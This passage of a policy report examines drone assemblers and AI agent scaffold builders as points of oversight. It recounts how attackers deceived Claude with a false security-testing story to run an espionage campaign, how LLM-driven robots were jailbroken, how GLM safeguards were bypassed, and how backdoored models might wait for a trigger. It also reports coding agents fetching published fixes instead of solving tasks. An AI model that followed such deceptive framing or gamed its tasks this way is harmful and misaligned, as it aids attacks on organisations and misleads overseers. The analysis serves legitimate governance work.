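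Production has grown even faster. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that Ukraine made 2,000 drones in 2022 and 4 million in 2025. Buchatskiy disputes the common view that the industry consists of "garage shops", and says one factory assembles 10,000 drones a month. About 33 factories of that size could have built all 4 million in a year. KSE Institute also finds that a few leading companies earn a large share of the revenue, though small ones keep entering the market.

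An inspectorate could therefore cover most of Ukraine's production by visiting a few dozen companies. That would be very useful for checking quality or fighting corruption, but less useful for preventing misuse, because a single drone can kill people and inspectors would miss the smallest workshops.

### What the Ukrainian state can ask of its suppliers

Ukrainian assemblers have many military customers. In an October 2025 survey that Savchii and Schönborn cite, 80% of manufacturers said they had sold directly to military units, 54% through closed purchases by the Defence Procurement Agency, and 46% through local communities. Units can also choose drones on a digital platform and have the agency pay. Under another scheme, they earn points for successful combat actions and exchange them for equipment.

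These schemes quickly reward assemblers whose drones work, but give them little reason to ask how a unit will use the drones, since the state has already approved the purpose. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy* also warns that the secrecy the system needs in wartime makes corruption easier.

The state's strongest hold over these companies was its control of their market. OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026) explains that Ukraine's leaders had informally banned arms exports to keep weapons for their own forces. The arms industry could produce about $50 billion worth of equipment in 2026, but the state planned to buy at most $13 billion worth. Companies with so much idle capacity had good reason to obey their main customer, but also to leave the country. In October 2025, 51% of drone manufacturers were considering moving production abroad. Security was the most common reason,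 followed by export restrictions.

President Volodymyr Zelensky has threatened to withhold state contracts from companies that make interceptor drones abroad "behind the state's back". That would be a real penalty, but OSW notes that Ukraine would struggle to punish some of the companies that have moved, because its army depends on their drones.

Ukraine has since tried to allow arms exports while keeping control of them. The first companies received permits in February 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies receive first permits for arms exports* (2026). Euronews' *Ukraine says it will open arms exports with drone deals* (2026) reports that on 28 April Zelensky announced "Drone Deals", agreements with friendly governments that set the terms for sales and joint production.

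A faster permit procedure took effect on 8 July. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) sets out its main conditions. The exporter must register with the State Export Control Service, and the buyer's country must have a Drone Deal. The contract must be worth more than about $340,000, unless it is for parts. The defence ministry and three security and intelligence agencies then have 30 days to review the application. If an agency doesn't respond in time, the sale counts as approved, so a doubtful sale could go through because an overworked official didn't respond.

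The checks also cover foreign buyers and intermediaries. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*, they must not have Russian owners or be under Ukrainian sanctions, and they need Ukraine's written consent to resell. For technology transfers, the importing government must guarantee that its manufacturers will build only the agreed quantities and tell Ukraine about any modifications. This would give Ukraine some control over foreign assemblers that use its designs, provided those governments enforce their guarantees.

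The new procedure had produced no permits by late September, according to Laichter's *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* (2026). Officials had not finished the list of eligible countries or the list of products too important to export. LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) reports that there were still none a week later. The commission that handles riskier applications had also stopped work for more than a month during the summer after a change of staff.

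Charges of 20% on finished products and 30% on parts may discourage lawful exports further. Laichter quotes an industry association's example in which a Chinese sensor sells for $150 and its Ukrainian equivalent costs $120 to make. If the Ukrainian company matched the Chinese price and paid the 30% charge, it would keep $105 and lose $15 on each sensor.

Ukraine's export system shows that a government can stop lawful drone assemblers from selling abroad, even when it wants them to sell. Ukrainian officials have not yet shown that they can approve safe sales quickly while still catching dangerous ones.

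### Russian plants with a state behind them

Russia's drone factory at Alabuga works for the Russian state, so foreign regulators mostly have to act on suppliers, and there are many. The Snake Island Institute reports that 97 Chinese suppliers provided engines, microchips, carbon fibre and other materials to sanctioned Russian drone makers.

Russian buyers have also begun to acquire the suppliers themselves. The institute says that Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker TAF, negotiated with a Chinese factory producing about 100,000 motors a month and hoped to buy its entire output, but Russian buyers bought the factory before he could complete the deal. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian company Vyriy, said another Chinese manufacturer suddenly had time for his orders because a Russian customer had bought its production lines and planned to move them to Russia.

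These stories come from Russia's competitors and don't show how common such purchases are. But an integrator that owns its motor factory no longer depends on an outside supplier that might refuse to sell to it. Controlling the component maker then means controlling the integrator, which foreign governments already find hard to do.

Some Russian integrators add very little. In October 2022 the state arms company Almaz-Antey announced an FPV drone that many experts believe was a Chinese racing drone with extra waterproofing, according to Tollast. The company put its own name on the aircraft but left the Chinese brand on the ground controller. A large defence company is no better than a workshop at assembling simple drones, so its size does not make it essential.

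Large-scale production is harder to replace. Buchatskiy says Ukraine's biggest FPV manufacturers took two to three years to reach it. Destroying or disrupting a big plant could therefore seriously set back an army that needs thousands of drones a month, even if dozens of workshops could build the same model.

### From the Islamic State's workshops to criminal groups

The Islamic State group was one of the first armed groups to build and modify drones in an organised way. In February 2016, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which later traced parts in Russian missiles, documented one of the armed group's workshops in Ramadi, an Iraqi city that government forces had recently retaken. They found commercial electronics and unfinished model aircraft made of light materials such as foam.

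In January 2017 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published papers from Mosul that show how bureaucratic the programme was. They include shopping lists for parts and standard forms for recording the purpose of each flight and checking equipment. The group's assemblers, buyers and operators were under one command, so none of them was likely to refuse a job.

Outsiders had a better chance of stopping Islamic State's purchases. A network around Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi-born businessman who had lived in Britain, used ordinary technology companies as cover to order drone equipment from commercial sellers. The United States killed Sujan in an air strike in December 2015. The group's drone attacks increased afterwards and peaked in 2017, then declined as it lost Mosul and Raqqa. Killing an important buyer may have slowed the drone programme, but losing the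 territory where the group could build and fly drones seems to have damaged it far more.

More recent groups often start with a complete commercial drone, which leaves even less for an assembler to do. Mexico's army reported about 260 attacks with bomb-dropping drones in the first eight months of 2023, many of them in areas where drug cartels were fighting each other. In August 2025 Colombian officials blamed a drone attack by dissident guerrillas for bringing down a police helicopter, which killed 13 officers. Reports of such attacks rarely identify who prepared the drone, so there is little evidence on whether a few specialists supply many groups or each group does its own work. If a few specialists prepare most of the drones, police could disrupt several groups by finding them.

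| | Contracted Ukrainian company | Russian state-backed plant | Armed group's workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Known to the state that buys from it, though unit workshops are harder to count | Location and products known abroad | Hidden until police, soldiers or informants find it |
| Ease of replacement | Easy for a small company, slow for a large producer | Slow at full scale | Easy if parts and skilled people remain |
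| Exposure to law | Contracts, export permits and criminal law | Little domestic restraint, while foreign sanctions mostly affect suppliers | Criminal law, but only after someone finds it |

The claim that integrators are a control point holds best for contracted companies. They know they are making weapons, the large ones are few, and the state can withhold money or permits. But their government wants most of the drones they make. Russia's government also wants the drones made at Alabuga, so the plant's visibility does not help a foreign overseer much. Almost every government wants to stop armed groups from assembling drones, but those groups are the hardest assemblers to find.

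### American rules on where parts come from

American buyers and regulators have a lot of influence over lawful assemblers, but they have used it mainly to keep out foreign parts. A 2019 defence law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese parts, which Tollast lists as flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals and control software. Motors and batteries are not on that list, so a drone can meet the rule and still depend on China for them.

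The restrictions also apply to the Drone Dominance Program, through which the Pentagon is buying cheap attack drones in several stages. Under the plan it announced in December 2025, the number of suppliers would fall from 12 to five, the number of drones per stage would rise from 30,000 to 150,000, and the target price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300. To enter, a Ukrainian assembler has to replace any banned Chinese electronics. In the Snake Island Institute poll, 23 of the 30 manufacturers said they would abandon Chinese parts if they had competitive alternatives.

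The change may be expensive. The programme set a price of $4,500 per drone in 2026, while a Ukrainian army unit agreed to pay about $513 each for FPV drones with similar main specifications, according to Laichter. Parts account for only some of the difference, because Ukrainian companies also have lower labour costs and make far more drones.

The Pentagon will also make its drone assemblers easier to supervise by choosing a few large suppliers. Five companies with government contracts would meet most of this report's tests for a good control point if the aim were to prevent theft or resale. They would not restrain the Pentagon itself, for the same reasons that other defence contractors would not.

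The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a much wider reach because almost every drone uses radio. In December 2025 it added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models on the list cannot get the authorisation companies need to import or sell them in the United States. People can still fly drones they already own, and shops can still sell models the FCC authorised earlier. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list, and products with enough American content, until the start of 2027.

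Companies can also apply for individual exceptions, for which they have to disclose a bill of materials that lists a product's parts and their origins. This could be the most useful part of the system for an overseer of integrators, because investigators who recovered a drone after an attack might use the list to identify its manufacturer and suppliers faster than Conflict Armament Research can by writing to hundreds of companies. But the list describes the drone as it left the factory, so it would not include a payload that the buyer added later.

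Rules about national origin and rules about weaponization can give opposite results. Suppose one company sells a new crop-survey drone with a Chinese flight controller, and another sells an American-made drone to a customer who plans to arm it. The FCC's rule blocks the crop-survey drone but doesn't apply to the American-made one, while a rule against weaponization would block only the second sale.

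Origin rules still have a reasonable purpose. Snake Island Institute warns that Chinese suppliers can remotely disable some of their communication systems and that the equipment may transmit private data. An army would be right to worry about both risks, but someone planning an attack with a single drone has little reason to care. The FCC's general rules also exempt up to five radio devices that a person builds for their own use, as long as the devices aren't built from a kit or sold.

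### When the assembler is also the user

When a Ukrainian brigade builds its own drones, the workshop has a commander and its soldiers are subject to military law. A criminal or terrorist who builds drones alone has no supervisor, so someone else has to notice or block what he is doing.

**Parts sellers** might notice, but his order would look like a hobbyist's. They are more likely to spot large purchases by an organised group. Tollast reports that in April 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeromotus, a company in the United Arab Emirates that had been supplying DJI drones to Russian importers. DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of small drones. Sanctions like this can remove a reseller, but buyers can find others. Buchatskiy describes the effect of China's controls on Ukraine as a game of "whack-a-mole", in which shell companies close and reopen under new names. She also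 says Ukraine gets around the controls partly because it has so many separate buyers.

China's September 2024 restrictions affected small orders by limiting postal shipments of motors, cameras and radio modules, according to the Snake Island Institute. Yet Ukraine's estimated drone production rose from 2.2 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Ukraine's wartime production is a poor guide to what an individual could manage, but an individual would need far fewer parts.

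**Flight software** is even harder to withhold. Tollast reports that Ukrainians modified ExpressLRS, a free program for long-range radio control, so that it worked on more frequencies and was harder to jam. Volunteers have written much of the software a small attack drone might need, including ExpressLRS, ArduPilot and Betaflight. ArduPilot's developers promise not to knowingly help anyone weaponize it, but they can't stop people from using their code. Under the standard definition of open-source software, a licence can't forbid particular uses, such as military ones. Even if the developers switched to a licence that did, people could keep using the versions they already had.

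A company that controls its own software has more power, but users can remove its restrictions. DJI's drones came with altitude limits, and both armies regularly reprogrammed them to remove such restrictions. In March 2022 users complained that DJI had quietly released an update that stopped them from reversing automatic updates. Tollast cites one account that people then modified the company's firmware 40 times in two years. Software locks may still stop careless or unskilled users, but once one skilled person has broken a lock, thousands of others may be able to use the result.

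Controlling explosives is a better way to find someone who plans to bomb people, because explosives have far fewer innocent uses than motors. The EU bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. These rules apply whether the buyer plans to use a drone, a car or a backpack.

A warning about a buyer of drone parts would be more informative if combined with a warning that the same person sought explosives. In the earlier screening example, a warning about a parts buyer left odds of about 1 to 22 that he intended to make a weapon. A second, equally reliable and independent warning from a chemical seller would raise those odds to about 2 to 1. Investigators who waited for both warnings would miss more would-be weapon makers, since each warning would catch only 90% of them. They would also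 need a legal way to combine the two warnings without keeping records on every hobbyist.

Controlling explosives is much less effective in a war zone, where armed groups can take ammunition from battlefields or captured stores. It also does nothing to stop drones that carry guns, or cameras to guide other attackers.

**Counter-drone defence** doesn't depend on knowing who built the drone or why. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, and in February these shot down 70% of the Shaheds intercepted in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. Savchii and Schönborn put the share of Shahed shoot-downs at 20%, probably because their figure covers a wider area or an earlier period. Both figures suggest that defenders can stop many of the drones that every earlier control failed to prevent.

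Defending with interceptors is expensive for anyone who isn't already at war. Savchii and Schönborn put the average price of an interceptor at $1,300 to $2,100, so 1,000 a day cost $1.3 million to $2.1 million, not counting crews or radar. Unlike Shaheds, small FPV drones may take off only a few kilometres from their target, which leaves very little time to react. Jamming is cheaper, but it can't stop drones that receive their commands through an optical fibre, and in a city it may disrupt other people's radios.

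A government could protect a stadium or an airport this way, but not every street. Controlling explosives is therefore probably the most effective measure against a lone builder in peacetime, and parts sellers can provide supporting evidence. Against an army or a group that holds territory, defenders have to rely much more on shooting down the drones and finding the workshops.

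## Software that turns AI models into agents

Building an AI agent can leave fewer records than building a drone at home, where a shop records the sale of the motors and battery. The agent's builder needs a computer, access to a model and a scaffold, and the scaffold may be free to download or short enough to write in an afternoon. Scaffold builders are therefore probably the hardest integrators to count. How much this matters depends on what a scaffold adds to a model and on who else can see what the agent does.

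### How a scaffold works

By itself, a language model only produces text. It can write a polite reminder about an overdue library book, but it cannot look up who borrowed the book or send the email. Suppose a town library builds an agent to do the whole job. The scaffold, which many researchers call a "harness", works like this:

1. It sends the model the library's standing instructions, the librarian's request and a list of tools. Here the tools can search the loan records, read the library's rules and send an email.
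2. The model replies with text in an agreed format, such as a request to search for books more than 14 days overdue.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, checks that the agent has permission, and runs the search. The model never touches the database.
4. The scaffold adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which writes its next request. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit, such as 40 steps.

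The model stores nothing between these calls, so the scaffold also has to provide memory. It might save a note that one member has reported a book lost, and shorten the conversation when it gets too long for the model to process. The builder can also use several agents. For example, a second copy of the model with different instructions could check each email against the library's rules before the scaffold sends it.

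Permissions determine what the agent can do without asking. The library might let the agent read loan records freely but require a librarian to approve any batch of more than 20 emails. Permissions can also affect how an agent does its task, sometimes in surprising ways. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on repairs to real software. In early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of the attempts by two families of models, the agent fetched the published repair instead of working one out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

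*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) notes a distinction between a workflow, in which the builder fixes the order of the steps in code, and an agent, in which the model chooses its own next step. An inspector could read a workflow and know nearly everything it will do. The inspector can also list an agent's tools and permissions, but not every way the model might combine them.

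| | Model developer chooses | Scaffold builder chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | How to train the model | Which model to use |
| Purpose | Which requests the model should refuse | What to tell the model about the job, truthfully or not |
| Tools | How the model asks for a tool | Which tools it gets and what they can reach |
| Memory | How much text the model can take in at once | What to save, shorten or delete |
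| Limits | Who may use the model, if the developer hosts it | When the agent stops and when a person must approve |

The loop would be the same if somebody replaced the loan records with another organisation's network and the email tool with hacking tools. The builder therefore makes most of the choices that turn a general-purpose model into a weapon. But the developer decides which requests the model should refuse, and a developer that hosts the model can also cut off the account, which a motor maker cannot do.

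### Gains that come from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues, nine of whom work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain why this division of labour is a problem for AI safety rules. Many of them assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computing power used to train it. If that were so, the developer could test the model before release and have a good idea of what people could do with it. Goemans and colleagues call improvements from other sources "non-model gains" and describe several kinds.

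**Systems gain** comes from scaffolds, tools and elaborate prompts. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for reading and debugging code. It was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw, and third parties have since built systems for similar work. Building a scaffold is cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the scaffold once its design is public.

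**Inference gain** comes from using more computing power while the model is running. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes how researchers rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could do, measured in the time a human would need. Without retraining, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 10.5 hours with ten million. A developer that tested it only on the smaller budget would have underestimated the length of the tasks it could do by a factor of more than three.

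**Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research suggesting that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training would. Outsiders can hardly measure these gains because the assets are secret, but only a few organisations hold them. Many of these organisations are governments that already buy AI models for military work, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

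**Embodiment gain** comes from giving the model a body, which means that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) can cause physical harm. Gong and colleagues describe research in which people jailbroke robots running on language models, including Clearpath's Jackal and Unitree's Go2. Both companies had signed the 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots, but the pledge does little to prevent the misuse of unarmed robots.

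Controls in this software may later help with two further problems. A model that keeps learning after release could drift away from the behaviour its developer tested, and large numbers of interacting agents could produce effects that testing a single model would not reveal.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that testing before release will miss more and more. They propose extra duties for firms whose products are significantly more capable than the models inside them, especially in coding, AI research or cybersecurity. They don't say how large an improvement counts as significant, and they ask researchers to develop better measurements. Google DeepMind has an interest in this proposal because it trains models and might prefer to share responsibility for them. But it also builds systems such as Big Sleep, so the extra duties could apply to it too.

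### The same model under different scaffolds

Researchers have tried to measure systems gain by running one model under several scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks, depending on the scaffold. But the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. The second comparison covers only two scaffolds, so it probably exaggerates how much the effect has shrunk.

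Other comparisons still found sizeable differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder software test with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on simulated customer service for a shop and found that changing the scaffold changed the result by up to four tasks out of 15. However, each agent tried each task only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

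Liu and Han tested seven models with three widely used scaffolds. Earlier work had shown that ten identical runs of one agent can differ by up to six points, so they repeated many of their own runs and compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between identical runs. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. On a larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons. The exceptions included OpenCode, which scored eight to nine points lower than the other scaffolds with one model, but 14 points higher than one of them with another model.

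*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on office and software work. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. For the tenth, a fairly small open-weight model, the gap was 39.2 points. Stronger models generally depended less on the scaffold. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found the same ranking of three models on long AI research tasks under all three scaffold settings it tested.

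All these studies compare one working scaffold with another, not with a bare model, which couldn't open a file or send an email. So a scaffold can be essential even though another one would do nearly as well. This weakens the case for integrators as a control point, because a suspicious customer whom a builder turns away can usually download something nearly as good elsewhere. A specialised system such as Big Sleep may be harder to replace, but none of these studies tested attacks, so they can't show whether it is.

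Scaffolds also affect how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on cases involving conduct rules for banks. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy. Averaged over four models, the scaffolds' scores ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. If somebody else builds an agent with a model, the developer's safety tests on that model may therefore be a weaker guide to the agent's behavior than a buyer hopes.

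### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to carry out much of a spying operation, which Paul, Weiss summarises in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The attackers, whom Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

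The attackers had built a complex scaffold around Claude Code that connected the model to the tools it needed and kept the work moving from one step to the next. They also falsely told Claude that it was helping a cybersecurity firm test defences. Claude then did 80–90% of the work without human help. The attackers had decided what the system was for, so that figure describes how the labour was divided, not the model's share of the responsibility.

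The attackers were themselves the integrators, so requiring integrators to refuse bad customers would not have helped. Anthropic could stop them because it hosted the model. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a team that investigates misuse identified the campaign. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and shared its findings with governments and other companies. Anthropic also added classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests.

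Anthropic could watch its model in use and withdraw it, whereas a chip maker usually learns about a diverted chip when somebody finds it in wreckage. But the false story got past Claude's safety training, and Anthropic discovered the campaign only after it had begun. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to emphasise its own part in ending the campaign.

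### Attacks with cheap and resold models in 2026

By late 2026 many attackers no longer needed to build a scaffold or open an account with a leading AI company. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers combined ready-made scaffolds, designed for authorised security testing, with cheap open-weight models or with model access that traders were illegally reselling. One such scaffold was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

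The rise appears to be recent, or official data may have been slow to show it. Only three weeks earlier, officials had warned of a coming surge but had not yet seen more exploitation of the flaws that AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

According to the NCSC, the agents exploited old weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but they were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people. They are also easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is mainly advice for defenders, and the agency says that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

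These attacks complicate the idea of a scaffold builder, because a security company that publishes a testing scaffold has made a component, and the attacker who connects it to a model and points it at a victim is the integrator. The NCSC named only six such scaffolds, so their makers are few enough for an overseer to talk to. But it also said that such tools come and go. Like ArduPilot's developers, their makers can't take back copies.

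A ban on these tools would not be an obvious improvement either. An authorised test and an attack can look identical on screen, because the difference is whether the network's owner consented.

### Should oversight stay with the model developer?

The simplest objection to overseeing scaffold builders is that no scaffold can make a weak model do something far beyond its abilities, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Liu and Han cite a test called Agents' Last Exam, in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold. The NCSC also emphasised the models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), which says progress in frontier models is changing the risk for every organisation.

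Goemans and colleagues accept that the best models still set the upper limit, but reply that more people can do harm as ordinary models improve, even if that limit does not change. A criminal does not need the best model if a cheaper one can find a forgotten password. This is a persuasive reason to expect more attackers, but it does not show that overseers should watch scaffold builders. If cheap models are good enough to make common scaffolds dangerous, overseers have at least as much reason to watch the release of those models.

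Another objection is that nobody can oversee so many builders. Goemans and colleagues would answer by focusing oversight on the few systems that greatly extend what a model can do. They suggest that developers watch public benchmarks and code-sharing sites for new techniques. This could work for a company that advertises its product's scores, but it would miss a private attacker, who has no reason to publish results.

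Developers may not need integrators' help to see how people use the models they host, but they receive no data when people run open-weight models privately. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because it hosted the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

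In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. A developer that monitors its newest closed model can therefore deny attackers a new ability for about half a year. After that, attackers can probably get a similar ability from an open-weight model, without anyone monitoring their use.

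More computing power might shorten even that delay. The Decoder reports that the length of hacking tasks models can do has been doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, a lag of six to seven months means that closed models can do tasks a little over twice as long as open-weight models can. Using five times as many tokens let GPT-5.3 Codex do tasks 3.4 times as long. If open-weight models benefit as much, an attacker who can afford the extra computing could use one to match what today's closed models do with their usual number of tokens, without waiting for a better open-weight model. This is a rough estimate because it combines two different measures of ability.

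Safety training offers little protection once people have the model's weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But an outside evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

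Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that it is too late to keep these abilities away from attackers, and attributes the same view to the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries. Delaying attackers is still useful, though. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks unaided, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Open-weight models can also help defenders, including those who could never get early access to a restricted model.

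Resold access can hide customers' identities from a model's developer. When a reseller passes customers' requests to a closed model, the developer can still read the requests and use classifiers to block some of them. But every request seems to come from the reseller, so the developer may not know whom to ban or report. If the developer closes the reseller's account, the reseller can open another one. Like the traders who send chips to Russia, the reseller is the party most likely to have some idea of who the customer is, but it has a financial incentive not to ask.

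### What builders and cloud companies could observe

Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers of unusually capable systems should test them for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, much as model developers already do. A company that hosts its own agent is well placed to do this because it can see the agent's instructions and tools and log every action. If customers download the scaffold and run it themselves, the company may see no more of how it is used than a motor maker sees of how its motors are used.

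Testing would be hardest on small companies. A company has to measure how much its scaffold adds to find out whether the duties apply to it, and Liu and Han's results suggest that this could be expensive. A study with 45 tasks detects a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and detecting a five-point difference four times out of five takes about 445 tasks. Popular scaffolds also get more than two new versions a day, so nobody could repeat a thorough evaluation for each one. Model developers could reduce the work by publishing what they have already tested and what the tests couldn't cover.

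A stricter option is to require some companies to register or get a licence. Goemans and colleagues warn that this requirement might protect established companies from competition and turn safety work into paperwork. It also would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

Many agents run in the cloud, and Goemans and colleagues describe three things that cloud companies might monitor:

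- **Who the customer is.** Identity checks are familiar from banking, but critics have argued that they conflict with privacy law when applied to cloud services.
- **What the customer's model reads and writes.** This is feasible when the cloud company runs the model as a service. A filter could check requests automatically and save only those that show signs of particular kinds of misuse. A customer who rents bare hardware controls the software on it, so monitoring would need new technical methods.
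- **How much computing the customer uses.** A sudden surge could indicate a large automated search for security flaws, but it could equally be a bank testing its own systems.

Combining these signals would protect privacy better than relying on one. In an invented example, a cloud company handles ten million innocent jobs a day and its filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, so staff would have to look into private work in 10,000 innocent jobs. If the company also required an unusual surge in computing, and 1% of innocent jobs had one, about 100 would remain. This calculation assumes that the two signals are unrelated. Real security testing would often trigger both, so the company would also have to verify which customers do such work legitimately. An attacker could avoid the second signal by working slowly.

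An attacker can also avoid cloud monitoring by waiting until a home computer can run a model as capable as today's best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the best models within a year or less.

Tang and Saadé, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology with funding from Microsoft, want to make agents easier to trace. They propose keeping records of what each agent did and who authorised it, and letting organisations withdraw an agent's permission when it behaves strangely. The library could give its agent a digital pass for sending email and cancel the pass if the agent started writing to strangers. This would help with agents whose owners cooperate, but attackers can run agents without identification. A detailed record of what everyone's agents do online would also appeal to spies and advertisers.

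| Party | What it could observe | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosting a model | Requests, replies and the account | Customers behind a reseller, and private copies of open-weight models | Reading customers' work |
| Provider hosting an agent | Instructions, tools and actions | Scaffolds that customers run themselves | Testing, especially for small firms |
| Cloud company | Identity, computing use and sometimes content | Agents on private computers | Surveillance of lawful customers |
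| Robot maker | Movements and sensor data, if the robot reports them | The reason for the task | Recordings of homes and workplaces |

### Responsibility inside an AI-driven robot

Robots that run on AI models have the difficulties of both hardware and software. Gong and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of these robots and sorted the risks by where they begin: in the model, in the robot's own machinery and software, in outside services such as cloud computing, or in wider legal and accountability issues. A risk can begin in one place and cause harm in another. Somebody might tamper with a model before the integrator receives it, and the robot might behave normally until a particular situation triggers the hidden change. An attacker who takes over a cloud service could also feed false information to a sound model.

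No single party can see the whole chain from an instruction to the model to the robot's movement as it runs. The model developer can check that its files are intact, the cloud company can check its servers, and the robot maker can record what the motors did. The integrator is best placed to test whether a bad instruction to the model can reach the motors, because only the integrator has put the parts together. The case for placing duties on integrators is stronger for robots than for ordinary software agents, because a robot's integrator usually has a workshop, a product and customers.

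The robot maker could still limit speed or force in the software that controls the motors, even though the integrator might not. These limits would hold whatever commands the model sends, so a jailbroken robot would be less dangerous, and the maker wouldn't need to know what the robot is for. But the limits would annoy customers who need the robot for heavy or urgent work, and a skilled integrator might remove them.

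Contracts can divide the technical work more easily than the responsibility for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the place where a user gives an instruction from the place where someone must check the result and answer for it. A hospital could let a general-purpose agent send tasks to its delivery robots, but patients would still expect the hospital to answer for a collision. Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move into prompts that nobody owns, tests or tracks. If a nurse told the agent that the robots could use the fire exit, that permission might still apply months later, and an inspector reading the hospital's official policy would not find it there.

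The argument is theoretical, but the remedy is fairly practical. Integrators could keep dated copies of a robot's instructions, permissions and software versions, and a log of its actions. From December 2027, EU law will require suppliers of some high-risk systems to share technical information with integrators. The log matters most after an incident, when investigators need to know whether the model gave a bad instruction, the robot misinterpreted a good one, or someone changed the model or the robot.

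A robot's cameras may film patients, children or the inside of a home, so an integrator could keep the instructions and motor commands for a year but delete the video after a few days unless something goes wrong. For a small company, text logs would also be much cheaper to store and protect than months of video. This approach would be more complicated than recording everything, and investigators would lose some evidence, particularly of misuse that nobody notices at the time.
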